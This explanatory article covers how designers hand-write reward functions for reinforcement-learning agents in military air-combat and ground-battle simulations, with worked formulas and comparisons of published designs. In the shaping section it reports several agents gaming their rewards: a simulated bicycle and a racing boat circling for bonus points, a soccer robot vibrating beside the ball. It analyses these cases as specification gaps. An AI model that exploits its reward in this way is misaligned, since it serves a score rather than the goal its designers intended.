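# Writing reward functions by hand for military agents, and the general problem of specifying values for reinforcement learners

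## What a reward function is and why military simulations use one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numbers that score what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores. The rule that produces those numbers is the reward function, and very often a person writes it by hand. Military researchers use reinforcement learning mostly to produce the behaviour of computer-generated forces, the simulated aircraft, tanks and companies that software controls in training and analysis. Such a force should win, survive, save ammunition and obey its rules of engagement (orders on when, where and against whom it may use force), and the designer has to express all of these goals in a score.

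### The vocabulary, with one aircraft

Suppose a simulated aircraft must fly to an area and come home. The *state* is the situation at one moment, which here means the aircraft's position, its fuel, and whether it has reached the area. An *action* is what the agent chooses at each step, such as a heading and a speed. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step. A designer might write a short reward function that gives minus 1 for every step, to represent fuel use, plus 5 the first time the aircraft reaches the area, and plus 10 when it lands, which ends the run.

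The *return* is the total reward of the run, usually with later rewards counting for less. If r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, then

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

In a run of three steps the aircraft takes off (−1), reaches the area (5 − 1 = 4) and lands at home (10 − 1 = 9). With γ = 0.9 the return is

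G = −1 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 9 = 9.89.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the return would be 12. With γ = 0, only the first reward would count, so taking off would look like a pure loss. When outcomes depend on chance, as they do with any missile shot, the agent aims for the highest average return.

How does a program get from these numbers to a policy? Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer Generated Forces using Open-Source Software*, explain one standard method, Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows if it takes action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, it corrects the estimate by a fraction α of the error:

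Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in the new state. If all estimates start at zero and α is 0.1, the first successful landing lifts the estimate for "fly home from here" from 0 to 0.9. On the next run, part of that value passes back to the leg before it. Now and then the agent picks a random action, since otherwise it would never find out whether something better exists. Realistic simulations have far too many states for a table of estimates, so a neural network stands in for the table. The mission itself enters this procedure only through r.

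### What the agents are for

Most published military work of this kind takes place in simulation, if only because training requires so much practice. In *Design of simulation-based pilot training systems using machine learning agents*, Källström, Granlund and Heintz (2022) ran 90,000 practice flights of ten simulated minutes each, a total of 15,000 hours, for one fairly simple task.

Military simulations often use artificial agents for training. A student in a flight simulator needs opponents and wingmen, and software costs less than a second pilot who learns nothing from the session. Demand for adaptive simulated opponents is still growing, according to *Computer-Generated Forces Team Behavior within Air Combat Simulations* (Reinisch, Ruther and colleagues, 2024). Agents are also used to analyse wargames. In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (2023), Möbius,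 Kallfass and colleagues from Airbus and the German armed forces trained an agent to command up to ten companies in a battalion-level ground battle. Their software replays a scenario many times so that an operator can compare tactics before a mission. The operator can also change the objective, for example from attacking as fast as possible to losing as few of one's own units as possible, and the same trained agent then moves its companies differently. Other agents control the turning and climbing of a single aircraft, as in the simulated dogfights of the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020. Möbius and colleagues also list logistics planning and cyber defence as uses.

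### Scripts, and what was wrong with them

Before learning methods became practical, people wrote the behaviour of simulated forces directly as rules, which could work very well. *Automated intelligent pilots for combat flight simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar, a rule-based system, flew every US fixed-wing aircraft in a continuous 48-hour exercise in 1997. By then it could carry out most of the missions that the US military flies in such aircraft. Developers built systems of this type by interviewing experts in flight tactics and turning their answers into rules. For simulated Army commanders in the same programme, the US defence research agency DARPA had to fund a separate effort to gather expert knowledge, because the existing material was not in a form that suited the engineers.

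*Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a doctoral thesis on simulated air combat, breaks the usual process into four steps. A training specialist writes down how the new opponent should behave. A subject matter expert, someone who knows the real force, refines the description. A programmer turns it into code. Then all three test the result together and fix it. The steps have to happen in that order, and the few people who can do them are busy.

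The deeper difficulty is that the opponent must react sensibly to anything that may come up in the simulation, and experts find it hard to say in advance everything they would do. Much of the missing behaviour therefore shows up only in the last step, and the three then have to go back to work. *Modelling CGFs for tactical air-to-air combat training* (Roessingh, Rijken and colleagues, 2011) had already listed access to expert knowledge among the problems of a Dutch project to build smarter opponents. Scripts also go out of date as tactics and equipment change. Toubman cites an estimate that the reuse rate is as low as 10 to 15%.

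Experienced pilots interviewed by Källström and colleagues discussed the limits of current synthetic opponents, whose hand-made behaviour often comes across as scripted, static and predictable. Once trainees work out the pattern, they may exploit it and neglect what the exercise is meant to teach. Instructors found it hard to change the behaviour themselves with the tools they had. In *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*, a 2023 paper from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Strand, Gorton and colleagues add that instructors end up steering the simulated aircraft by hand when they should be watching their students.

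Predictability can also be useful. Källström and colleagues surveyed 25 Swedish fighter and test pilots, who rated the ability to give an opponent fixed, repeatable behaviour as important in every phase of training. A beginner learning to work a new radar is better off with an enemy that flies the same path each time. The pilots also wanted to be able to explain, after the exercise, why a simulated opponent had fired when it did. This is fairly easy with a script but not with a neural network, which is a disadvantage of learned behaviour.

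### From rules of behaviour to rules for scoring it

According to Källström and Heintz, designers hoped that instructors could state the goals and character of a simulated pilot in their own professional language instead of programming its behaviour. The algorithm would learn the rest. Programs that had learned to beat champions at Go, poker and StarCraft made this seem realistic.

Learning removes most of the need to write rules of behaviour. Some remain: Toubman's agents choose from a stock of rules, and the orders that Möbius and colleagues' agent gives, such as "attack" or "move", trigger routines that experts must still write with care. But learning also requires a rule for scoring behaviour, which can be as hard to write as the script it replaces. A pilot can often say what to do in a given situation, but it is much harder to say how many points a lost wingman is worth against a destroyed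 target, or how many missiles a safe return is worth. Mistakes are also harder to trace, because a bad number in a reward function can shift the agent's behaviour everywhere, while a bad line in a script produces a bad action in the situation it covers, and the programmer can find the line.

A good reward function is hard to write, Toubman argues, because the designer has to decide when to reward, what to reward and how much. Toubman does accept the claim in a 2016 paper by Nowé and Brys that coming up with a reward function is often quite straightforward, but only for *some* reward function. Toubman adds that nobody has a clear definition of good behaviour in air combat. Winning the fight is a doubtful goal for a training opponent, because the air force wants the opponent that teaches the trainee most. A reward for winning gives the agent no reason to make human mistakes, which the pilots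 in the Swedish study wanted from synthetic enemies so that students could learn to punish them.

### Two gaps

The designer's *intended objective* (what they want, whether or not it is written down) can differ from the *written reward*, and both can differ from the *learned behaviour* (what the agent does after training). A *specification gap* occurs when the behaviour that scores highest under the written reward is not the one the designer had in mind. If the agent fails to find that highest-scoring behaviour, there is a *learning gap*.

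The reward function for the aircraft above has a specification gap, because it gives 10 points for landing whether or not the aircraft has been to the area. This does no harm in the three-step mission, where taking off and landing again at once earns −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, less than the 9.89 for doing the job. But if the area is one step further out, the mission takes five steps, with rewards of −1, −1, 4, −1 and 9. Its return falls to about 6.5, and the best policy is to take off and land straight away. Without discounting, the full mission would still earn more, 10 points against 8, so the problem comes from the landing bonus and the discount factor together. A designer who had tested only the nearer area would not have seen it. Once noticed, it is easy to fix by giving the 10 points only if the aircraft has visited the area first.

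Källström and colleagues met a milder case in their 90,000 practice flights. Three agents had to escort three intruders out of protected airspace. At each step all three agents received the same reward, namely minus the sum, over the intruders, of the distance from each intruder to its nearest defender:

r = −(d₁ + d₂ + d₃).

The agents learned to split up and take one intruder each, which is the right tactic. In later tests, all-agent teams and teams with one human member both succeeded 80% of the time. But the agents turned almost constantly, while the human pilots mostly flew straight. The reward did not penalize rough handling of the aircraft, so the agents had no reason to avoid it. The missing penalty is only part of the explanation, because the researchers also blame the low-level controls they gave the agents, and the test was small (three people, five runs each). Still, the constant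 turning is a real defect in a simulated wingman that is supposed to pass for a human pilot, and the score could not measure it.

Strand and colleagues ran into the learning gap. Their agent flew as wingman and had to hold a given position relative to a lead aircraft. The reward was a single line,

r = exp(−a d²),

where d is the distance in metres from the assigned position and a is 5 × 10⁻⁷. This gives 1 at the exact spot, about 0.97 at 250 metres and 0.61 at one kilometre, and practically nothing at five kilometres. It is hard to think of a more faithful score for keeping formation. In one training run the agent levelled off after the equivalent of 1,290 flight hours, and it then came within 250 metres of its position in 7,597 of 9,000 test flights. Yet when the team repeated the training with the same reward, only about half of the runs gave a similar agent. The others seemed to have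 learned nothing. The team did not measure the proportion exactly, and suspects chance differences in how the network and the flights started out.

Chance inside the simulation can have a similar effect. Toubman points out that a well-judged missile shot sometimes misses, and an agent rewarded only for winning may then get no reward for it and become less likely to use a good tactic.

The two gaps can look the same from outside, since in both cases the aircraft does something its designer did not want. The score usually helps to tell them apart. The failed wingmen scored close to zero, so the training needed checking, including the algorithm's settings and the starting positions. If the score is high but the behaviour is still wrong, the reward function needs rewriting, and a better learning algorithm may even make things worse. With the area moved further out, for example, a mediocre learner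 might never discover the trick of landing at once and would keep flying the mission, while a perfect one would never leave the airfield's surroundings.

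## What hand-written combat rewards contain

Lockheed Martin built the program PHANG-MAN to fly a simulated F-16 in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, where it came second among eight teams' programs in one-on-one combat. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) lists every term and constant in PHANG-MAN's reward function, which shows what a designer adds when a score for winning gives too little to learn from.

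### The score that came with the simulator

The simulator had no bullets. An aircraft did damage for as long as its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose. If d is the distance in feet, the damage per second was

D = (3000 − d) / 2500,

which is 1 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet. After 300 seconds the fight was a draw. The simulator's own reward counted only the damage that the agent had dealt.

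This reward measures success well, but it is very sparse. An untrained agent that moves its controls at random will almost never keep a moving target within a 2-degree cone, so it may never receive a reward. The simulator gave no reward for getting closer or flying smoothly.

The training settings made the problem worse. The agent chose its controls 50 times a second, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward two seconds away counted for 37% of its value and one ten seconds away for less than 1%. In one fight Pope and colleagues describe, the winning shots came after about 1,100 steps, or 22 seconds. With this discounting, an agent gains little from manoeuvring for a shot that far ahead unless it is also rewarded for good position on the way. The team therefore used advice from fighter pilots to add shaping terms (extra rewards for intermediate progress).

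### The added terms

The most interesting term scores the position of the two aircraft relative to each other. It uses two angles. The *track angle* is how far the agent's nose points away from the opponent, so 0 degrees means pointing straight at it. The *adverse angle* is how far the agent is from the opponent's tail: 0 degrees is directly behind the opponent and 180 degrees is directly in front of its nose. Dividing each by 180 gives two numbers between 0 and 1, here called t (track) and a (adverse). The term is

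r = (t − 2) × S(a) − t + 1, with S(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−18(a − 0.5))).

S works as a smooth switch. It is almost 0 when the agent is behind the opponent, almost 1 when it is in front, and one half when it is level with the opponent's wing. With S rounded to 0 or 1, three positions come out as follows:

- The agent is directly behind the opponent and pointing at it (t = 0, a = 0): r = (0 − 2) × 0 − 0 + 1 = +1.
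- The opponent is directly behind the agent and pointing at it (t = 1, a = 1): r = (1 − 2) × 1 − 1 + 1 = −1.
- The two aircraft are head-on (t = 0, a = 1): r = (0 − 2) × 1 − 0 + 1 = −1.

When the agent is well in front of the opponent, t cancels out of the formula and the score is −1 whichever way the agent points. Meeting the opponent head-on therefore scores as badly as having it on the agent's tail, and turning to face an opponent that is already facing the agent gains nothing. Behind the opponent, the score is 1 − t, which rewards pointing at it. The agent can improve a bad position only by getting behind the opponent.

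The other terms are simpler:

- *Closure* gives points for approaching from behind, about 1 per step at 500 feet per second. It fades at shorter range (by half at 2,900 feet) so that the agent does not rush past its target.
- *Own guns* gives up to 3 points per step when the agent's nose is within 1 degree of the opponent, at a range of roughly 1,000 to 2,900 feet.
- *Opponent's guns* takes away up to 3 points when the opponent has the agent in its sights, over the wider range of roughly 400 to 4,100 feet.
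- *Minimum altitude* takes away up to 4 points below about 1,300 feet, which leaves a margin of 300 feet above the height at which the simulator ends the fight.
- *Minimum distance* takes away up to 2 points for coming within about 800 feet of the opponent from behind, where the agent might overshoot.

### Three policies and a selector

PHANG-MAN consists of three separately trained policies, each of which can fly the whole fight, and a fourth, the selector, which chooses among them ten times a second. Each policy's reward uses only some of the terms above. The table gives the size of each term per step, with a dash where a policy's reward omits it.

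| Term | Control zone | Aggressive shooter | Conservative shooter | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | −1 to +1 | – | – | – |
| Pointing away from the opponent | – | 0 to −1 | 0 to −1 | 0 to −1 |
| Closure from behind | about 1 at 500 ft/s | – | – | – |
| Own guns | 3 | 2 to 4, more at close range | 3 | 5 |
| Opponent's guns | −3 | −2 to −4, more at close range | −3 | −5 |
| Minimum altitude | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
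| Minimum distance | −2 | – | – | – |

The control-zone policy is named after the area behind an aircraft where pilots consider a pursuer impossible to shake off. The two shooters replace the relative-position term with −t^(4/9), which omits the adverse angle. A head-on meeting, the worst case for the control-zone policy, therefore scores 0, the term's highest possible value, so the shooters learn to attack from every side, including head-on. The exponent increases the penalty for small errors. An agent pointing 18 degrees off its target loses 0.36 points per step, compared with 0.1 under a plain −t.

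The shooters' rewards differ only in how the gun terms vary with distance. The aggressive shooter gets more reward for close shots, and it takes shots that do heavy damage but may leave it open to a counter-attack. The conservative shooter gets the same reward at any range in the band, and it tries to hold a firing position, even a distant one.

The four policies use the same learning algorithm, and the three flying policies also have the same observations and network size. They differ mainly in their rewards, but both shooters also began each training fight with one aircraft already in the other's sights, and with ten times the normal health, to give them more practice at shooting and being shot at.

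Pope and colleagues designed the selector's reward to be close to the official score. Its gun terms resemble the damage formula and outweigh the rest. They kept a small penalty for pointing away from the opponent because the gun terms alone are sparse. They also kept an altitude penalty because switching between policies could fly the aircraft into the ground, even though each policy had learned to avoid it.

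### Playbacks, win counts and the final

The team chose the reward terms largely by judging playbacks. Experts, including a former pilot and an Air Force officer, watched a few playbacks of each policy, and the team adjusted the rewards until it arrived at the forms above. It also played 25 matches against each of five benchmark opponents and used the results to revise the rewards. The paper gives no individual reason for most of the constants.

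The comparison that comes closest to testing the reward covers 13 versions of the complete agent. Each version played 100 matches against each of three opponents, which were the first version of PHANG-MAN, the conservative shooter alone and the aggressive shooter alone. Wins minus losses rose from 52 for the first version to 134 for the one that Lockheed Martin submitted. A version whose selector received only the two gun terms of the reward scored 91.

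The two missing penalties probably account for some, but perhaps not all, of the difference of 43. The gun-only version lost 59 matches, about as many as the submitted version's 57, but it won only 150 to the other's 191 and drew the rest. An agent that earns nothing for keeping its nose near the opponent could well let more fights run out of time.

But the gun-only version also differed from the submitted one in its control-zone policy, which had trained for four weeks instead of three, and the paper does not state how long the gun-only version's selector trained. One more day of training raised the score of an otherwise identical version from 116 to 134. Two later versions are a closer comparison because they used the full selector reward with the same sub-policies as the gun-only agent. They scored 119 and 126, although they also trained from a different mix of starting positions.

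Earlier in the series, the team changed the selector's reward and added a third sub-policy in the same step, so the rise from 95 to 111 could come from either. Each version was also trained only once, and luck in the matches alone gives each total a standard deviation of about 14. The two penalties probably helped, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much.

At the trials, PHANG-MAN beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, often with shots from head-on or from the side. The simulator gave the agent exact positions and speeds, which no real aircraft's sensors provide. In the final of the team tournament, PHANG-MAN lost to an agent from Heron Systems that pressed its head-on attacks even closer. PHANG-MAN had the opponent in its sights 7% more often, but from further away, so it did less damage each time. It also tended to break off its attacks inside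 800 feet.

Pope and colleagues suspect that training with ten times the normal health taught the agent to value its next position over immediate damage. They add that the agent could not see how much health its opponent had left and earned no extra reward for defeating it, so it failed to finish fights it had nearly won.

Another possible cause is the reward formulas. Official damage was greatest at 500 feet. But the reward for the agent's own guns shrank below 1,000 feet and was only about 2% of its full size at 800, while the penalty for the opponent's guns stayed close to full size down to 500. So in a head-on pass at 700 feet, the agent could lose points and gain hardly any, even though official damage was near its highest at that range. If that is why the agent turned away, it was doing what the written reward favoured, and the fault was a specification gap.

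### Four numbers for a ground battle

A combat reward can also be very short. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) trained an artificial commander on TigerClaw, a scenario that US Army experts wrote and researchers rebuilt in the computer game StarCraft II. An armoured Blue force must cross a dry riverbed and defeat the Red force on the other side. Blue gets +10 for each of its units that crosses and each Red unit it destroys, and −10 for each of its units that retreats back across the riverbed and each unit it loses.

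If a unit reaches the far bank and Red then destroys it, the two scores cancel, so the crossing is worth as much as the unit. Losing one unit to destroy one of Red's scores zero, and a scout unit counts as much as a tank unit. Perhaps the Army would accept these values for a supporting attack, which is meant to open the way for the main force, but the paper contains no argument for them.

The crossing points are meant to make Blue attack. For a second scenario, in which Blue has to defend Fort Irwin in California, Dabholkar and colleagues dropped the crossing points and left the rest unchanged.

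The figure of 10 matters only in relation to the other rewards, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. *Light Aircraft Game* (Cao, 2025) describes an air-combat environment that gives +200 for shooting down an enemy and −200 for crashing or being shot down by an enemy missile. Shooting down an enemy aircraft again counts exactly as much as losing one's own. But the environment also gives small rewards and penalties at each step for altitude, speed and position, so the size of the 200 matters relative to those. Cao gives no reason for choosing it.

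### Exchange rates

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) explains some of its reward values. Its agents fight in teams in a two-dimensional simulation. The reward for fighting gives an agent 1 to 2 points for a kill, subtracts 2 for losing its own aircraft or destroying a friendly one, and subtracts 5 for leaving the area. These values are meant to make failures outweigh successes. An agent that destroys two opponents and then leaves the area gets at most 2 + 2 − 5 = −1.

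The sum comes out this way only without discounting. The discount factor is 0.95, so if the agent makes two top-scoring kills at once and leaves the area five steps later, the penalty counts for only 3.9 points at the time of the kills, and the total is slightly positive. Staying inside after the kills is still better, but if the only way to get them is a chase that ends outside the area, the chase may be worthwhile.

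The same numbers set the penalty for crossing the edge of the map at two and a half times the penalty for losing the aircraft. No air force would rank the two this way. Selmonaj and colleagues explain that agents may leave the area less often, so each case needs a larger penalty for the agent to learn from it. This helps with training but has little to do with what a commander would want. A single number in a reward often has to both help the agent learn and reflect what a commander wants, and a reader cannot tell from the number which purpose determined it.

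They also tested alternatives, which few papers in this field do. Their reward for escaping consists only of penalties. They tried adding 0.1 points for every step that an agent spent more than 13 km from its opponents, and subtracting 0.1 for every step within 6 km, but the agents trained with penalties alone survived longest. With the distance bonus, an agent could get itself destroyed and still finish with a positive total, because twenty steps at long range make up for the loss of the aircraft and an episode can last 300 steps. A variant that also rewarded high speed led agents to fly out of the area more often.

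In another test, friendly fire took 2 points from the victim as well as the shooter. Agents then hit their own side less often, but more fights ended in a draw. Selmonaj and colleagues kept the original reward because it performed better, and concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance. This may be reasonable for a simulator meant to explore tactics, but they used the win rate to settle a question of values, namely how many of one's own aircraft it is acceptable to shoot down.

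Their results were mixed for the team's commander, a policy that orders each aircraft to attack a particular opponent or to flee. A bonus of 0.1 for sensible orders raised the win rate from 55.9% to 63.7% in the best configuration, but lowered it from 60.6% to 59.1% when one network commanded all the aircraft jointly.

Later the same year, much the same group used quite different values in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), which moved to three dimensions and had separate rewards for engaging, attacking and defending. The attack policy gets 1 to 10 points for a kill, with the most for a kill from behind. It loses 5 points for crashing or being destroyed and 0.1 for each shot, so firing fifty shots is penalized as much as losing the aircraft. Under the earlier reward, an agent that destroyed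 one opponent and then died could at best break even, but now it can come out 5 points ahead. The commander has a simpler reward, with 1 to 5 points for a kill and the same 5-point penalty, so it can still only break even at best on such an exchange. The paper doesn't justify these values.

### Weights, and judgement in other places

Other designers state their priorities as weights. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, use

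r = 0.3 × result + 0.4 × advantage + 0.3 × threat.

The agent receives +1000 for a win or −1000 for a defeat, once, at the end. The advantage term is between 0 and 1 at each step and is highest when the agent points at a nearby enemy. The threat term is between 0 and −1 and becomes more negative as an enemy missile approaches.

Position has a slightly larger weight than winning, but the weights alone don't show how much each matters, because they multiply terms of very different sizes. A win adds 300 points and one step of perfect position adds at most 0.4, so even without discounting it would take 750 such steps to equal a win. Li and colleagues chose the weights "empirically" and kept them fixed in all experiments. Their advantage term, like the one for PHANG-MAN's shooters, ignores which way the enemy is facing, so it gives full credit for a head-on approach.

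Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the same advantage and threat formulas in *DRG-MAPPO* and add terms for wins, kills, losses and leaving the area. They give the sizes of these terms only as symbols, so a reader cannot work out how much any one counts relative to another. They report that their aircraft learned to concentrate fire on one target although the reward did not include a term for doing so, and they present this as a way of avoiding "reward over-engineering".

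This is only partly convincing. During training, the designers also taught the network to predict which enemy to attack first, using a hand-written formula to supply the correct answers. The formula gives priority to enemies that are close and to enemies that friendly missiles are already tracking, so it favours concentrated fire. The designers still made that judgement, but they put it in the training labels instead of the reward.

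Designers also have to decide whether to score each aircraft separately or the team as a whole. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, score the team. For each Blue-Red pair, their reward measures how well the Blue aircraft points at the Red one while the Red one points away. It averages this over all pairs and adds a term for speed. It has no term for winning, shooting or surviving.

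In informal tests with individual rewards, the aircraft pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings of the agents rewarded as a team recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. The pilots' review is encouraging, but Dantas and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison of the two kinds of reward.

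Selmonaj and colleagues did compare rewards with and without sharing, in their two-dimensional simulation, and got the opposite result. Of the three fighting rewards they tried, the one that added half of the teammates' rewards to each agent's own performed worst. The weaker of their two aircraft types did worse in training under sharing, and they suspect it had learned to let its partner do the work. The two studies differ too much to settle whether sharing helps. Selmonaj and colleagues mixed two aircraft types and scored mainly kills and losses, while the other study used identical aircraft and scored position.

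Nearly all the air-combat designs reward pointing at the enemy or getting behind it, give points for kills and losses or for the final result, and penalize flying too low or leaving the area. They differ in the sizes of these rewards and penalties. This is not surprising if, as Toubman observes, evaluating intermediate positions in air combat is a long-standing problem with no straightforward solution.

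Better tools would at least let designers see how each term affects the reward. In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) released an open simulator for long-range air combat. Its reward is a sum of separately weighted terms, such as those for geometry, altitude, missile launches, evasion, survival and winning. A designer can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero, and can use a breakdown function to get each term's contribution and plot them side by side. For PHANG-MAN, such a plot could have shown that the reward for the agent's own guns disappeared inside 1,000 feet, where the official damage score was highest.

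## Sparse rewards and shaping terms

A reward is *sparse* if the agent seldom receives one, for example only after winning a fight, and *dense* if it receives one at nearly every step. A win-only reward is as sparse as a reward can be, but it is faithful to the designer's goal. Toubman points out that its information is certain, because winning is desirable and losing is not, and the designer doesn't have to judge whether a turn at long range was a good idea.

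The drawback of a sparse reward is the amount of practice it takes. Suppose an agent must pick the right one of four manoeuvres ten times in a row to get a hit. An untrained agent that picks at random succeeds about once in 4¹⁰ attempts, which is roughly a million. If each attempt takes one minute of simulated flight, the agent flies for two years on average before its first reward, and until then it has nothing to learn from. The Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero also received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but a game of Go always has a winner, so even two unskilled players produce a useful score every time. Two unskilled pilots usually fly past each other without a hit and get no reward.

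Designers therefore add shaping terms, as Lockheed Martin's team did for PHANG-MAN. These terms come from the designer's knowledge of the task and can be wrong. Toubman cites a robot hand that had to stack blocks and earned an intermediate reward for grasping one. In one case, it learned a grip that made stacking impossible. Toubman also describes a gun-fighting simulation by Leuenberger and Wiering in which an aircraft earned up to 0.1 points per step for altitude, to keep it airborne, and 5 points for each bullet that hit. Fifty steps at maximum height were worth as much as a hit. To judge whether the altitude reward is too large, the designer has to guess in advance how long a fight will last and how often bullets will hit.

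### Paid to fly in circles

Suppose an aircraft starts ten steps from its target and earns 20 points for arriving, which ends the run. To speed up learning, the designer adds 1 point for every step that brings it closer and subtracts nothing for moving away. Flying straight in earns 10 + 20 = 30 points.

The aircraft can also fly a small circle, two steps closer and two steps back, so that its distance goes 10, 9, 8, 9, 10. Each lap earns the aircraft 2 points. After 15 laps it has matched the reward for the whole mission, and if it keeps circling, its total grows without limit unless rewards are discounted.

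Discounting limits the total return, but the limit can be too high to prevent circling. With γ = 0.99, circling forever returns (1 + γ) / (1 − γ⁴) = 50.5. Flying straight in returns 27.8, with 9.6 from the bonus and 18.3 from the arrival, so the best policy is still to circle.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a program trained to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) reports that when the program earned reward for moving towards the goal, it rode in small circles, collecting reward on each approach without ever arriving. The same paper mentions a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. In a better-known case of the same kind, a boat-racing program circled for bonus points instead of finishing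 the race.

In a controlled test, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a 9 × 9 grid with a single opening in a line of wall or lava. In 20 runs, the agents earned a bonus for getting closer to the goal and received no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 learned the task, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every test.

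Penalizing every step instead of rewarding progress encourages an agent to explore and finish quickly, but it can cause the opposite problem. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid lava. The rewards are −1 for lava, −0.9 for each ordinary step and 0 for the goal, with γ = 0.9. These are in a sensible order, but wandering forever scores −0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = −9 and stepping into the lava scores −1, so an agent far from the goal scores highest by ending the run in the lava. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rewards that all ranked lava below ordinary ground and ordinary ground below the goal. For 90.5% of them, some other policy did better than the highest-scoring one at reaching the goal, avoiding the lava or both, without doing worse on either.

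### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus that avoids the circling problem. The designer chooses a function Φ (phi), called the potential, which gives every state a number, higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward, the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

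*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) restates the theorem that any policy optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it.

The proof consists of adding up the bonuses over a run. For three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). They cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). In a run of T steps everything between the first and last states cancels in the same way (mathematicians call this telescoping), and the total is

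γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the designer sets Φ to zero in every state that ends the run, the total is −Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), provided Φ is bounded. Either way, the total depends only on the starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. This holds even when outcomes are random, because the total is the same on every path from the same start.

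If the circling aircraft's potential is minus its distance from the target, the first step of the lap, from 10 to 9, gives 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09 points. The other three give 1.08, −0.91 and −0.90. With discounting, the lap is worth 0.39 points instead of 1.99, and circling forever is worth 10. Flying straight to the target also earns a bonus of 10 points, since the total is −Φ(s₀) on any route. Only the direct route adds the 18.3 points for arriving, so the aircraft now flies to its target.

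Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that no other form of bonus can guarantee this when the designer knows nothing about how the environment works. Most combat shaping lacks this guarantee. For instance, PHANG-MAN's position term rewards the agent for every step it spends behind its opponent, however long it stays there.

### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem covers which policy an agent should end up with, but not how long the agent takes to learn it. Wiewiora's comparison of two Q-learners, which keep a table of estimated returns as described in the first section, helps explain why. One receives the potential-based bonus. The other receives no bonus, but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, the two make the same corrections to their tables, and that they also behave identically with the usual ways of choosing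 actions.

A potential is thus a first guess at how good each state is. The ideal guess would be each state's true value under the best policy, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent. If the guess is bad, the agent has to unlearn it. Wiewiora warns that if the starting estimates are too low, the time needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

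To measure how much the guess matters, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared agents that received only the reward for reaching the goal with agents that also received an exact potential-based bonus. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. They ran each combination of task, bonus and field of view ten times, with 3 million steps per run.

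On the lava grid, the success rate averaged over all of training was 0.56 without a bonus, 0.45 with the straight-line potential and 0.84 with the shortest-path potential. The difference between 0.56 and 0.45 could easily be due to chance. Agents without a bonus mostly failed because they never found the opening. The shortest path leads through the opening, while the straight line often points into the lava.

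On the wall grid, agents that could see only a 5 × 5 area averaged 0.94 without shaping, compared with 0.82 with the straight-line potential and 0.65 with the shortest-path potential. Three of the ten shortest-path runs went round in loops and never learned, although with so few runs the drop to 0.65 was not statistically significant. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of the formula, which gives a small reward for standing still when the potential is negative. For example, an aircraft that stays ten steps from its target gets 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 points per step. They shifted the potential so that standing still lost points instead, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown. Potential-based shaping also did slightly worse than hoped in a grid-world test in *RECREG* (2026), a study of safe reinforcement learning, where it made learning less stable and led to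 a suboptimal result.

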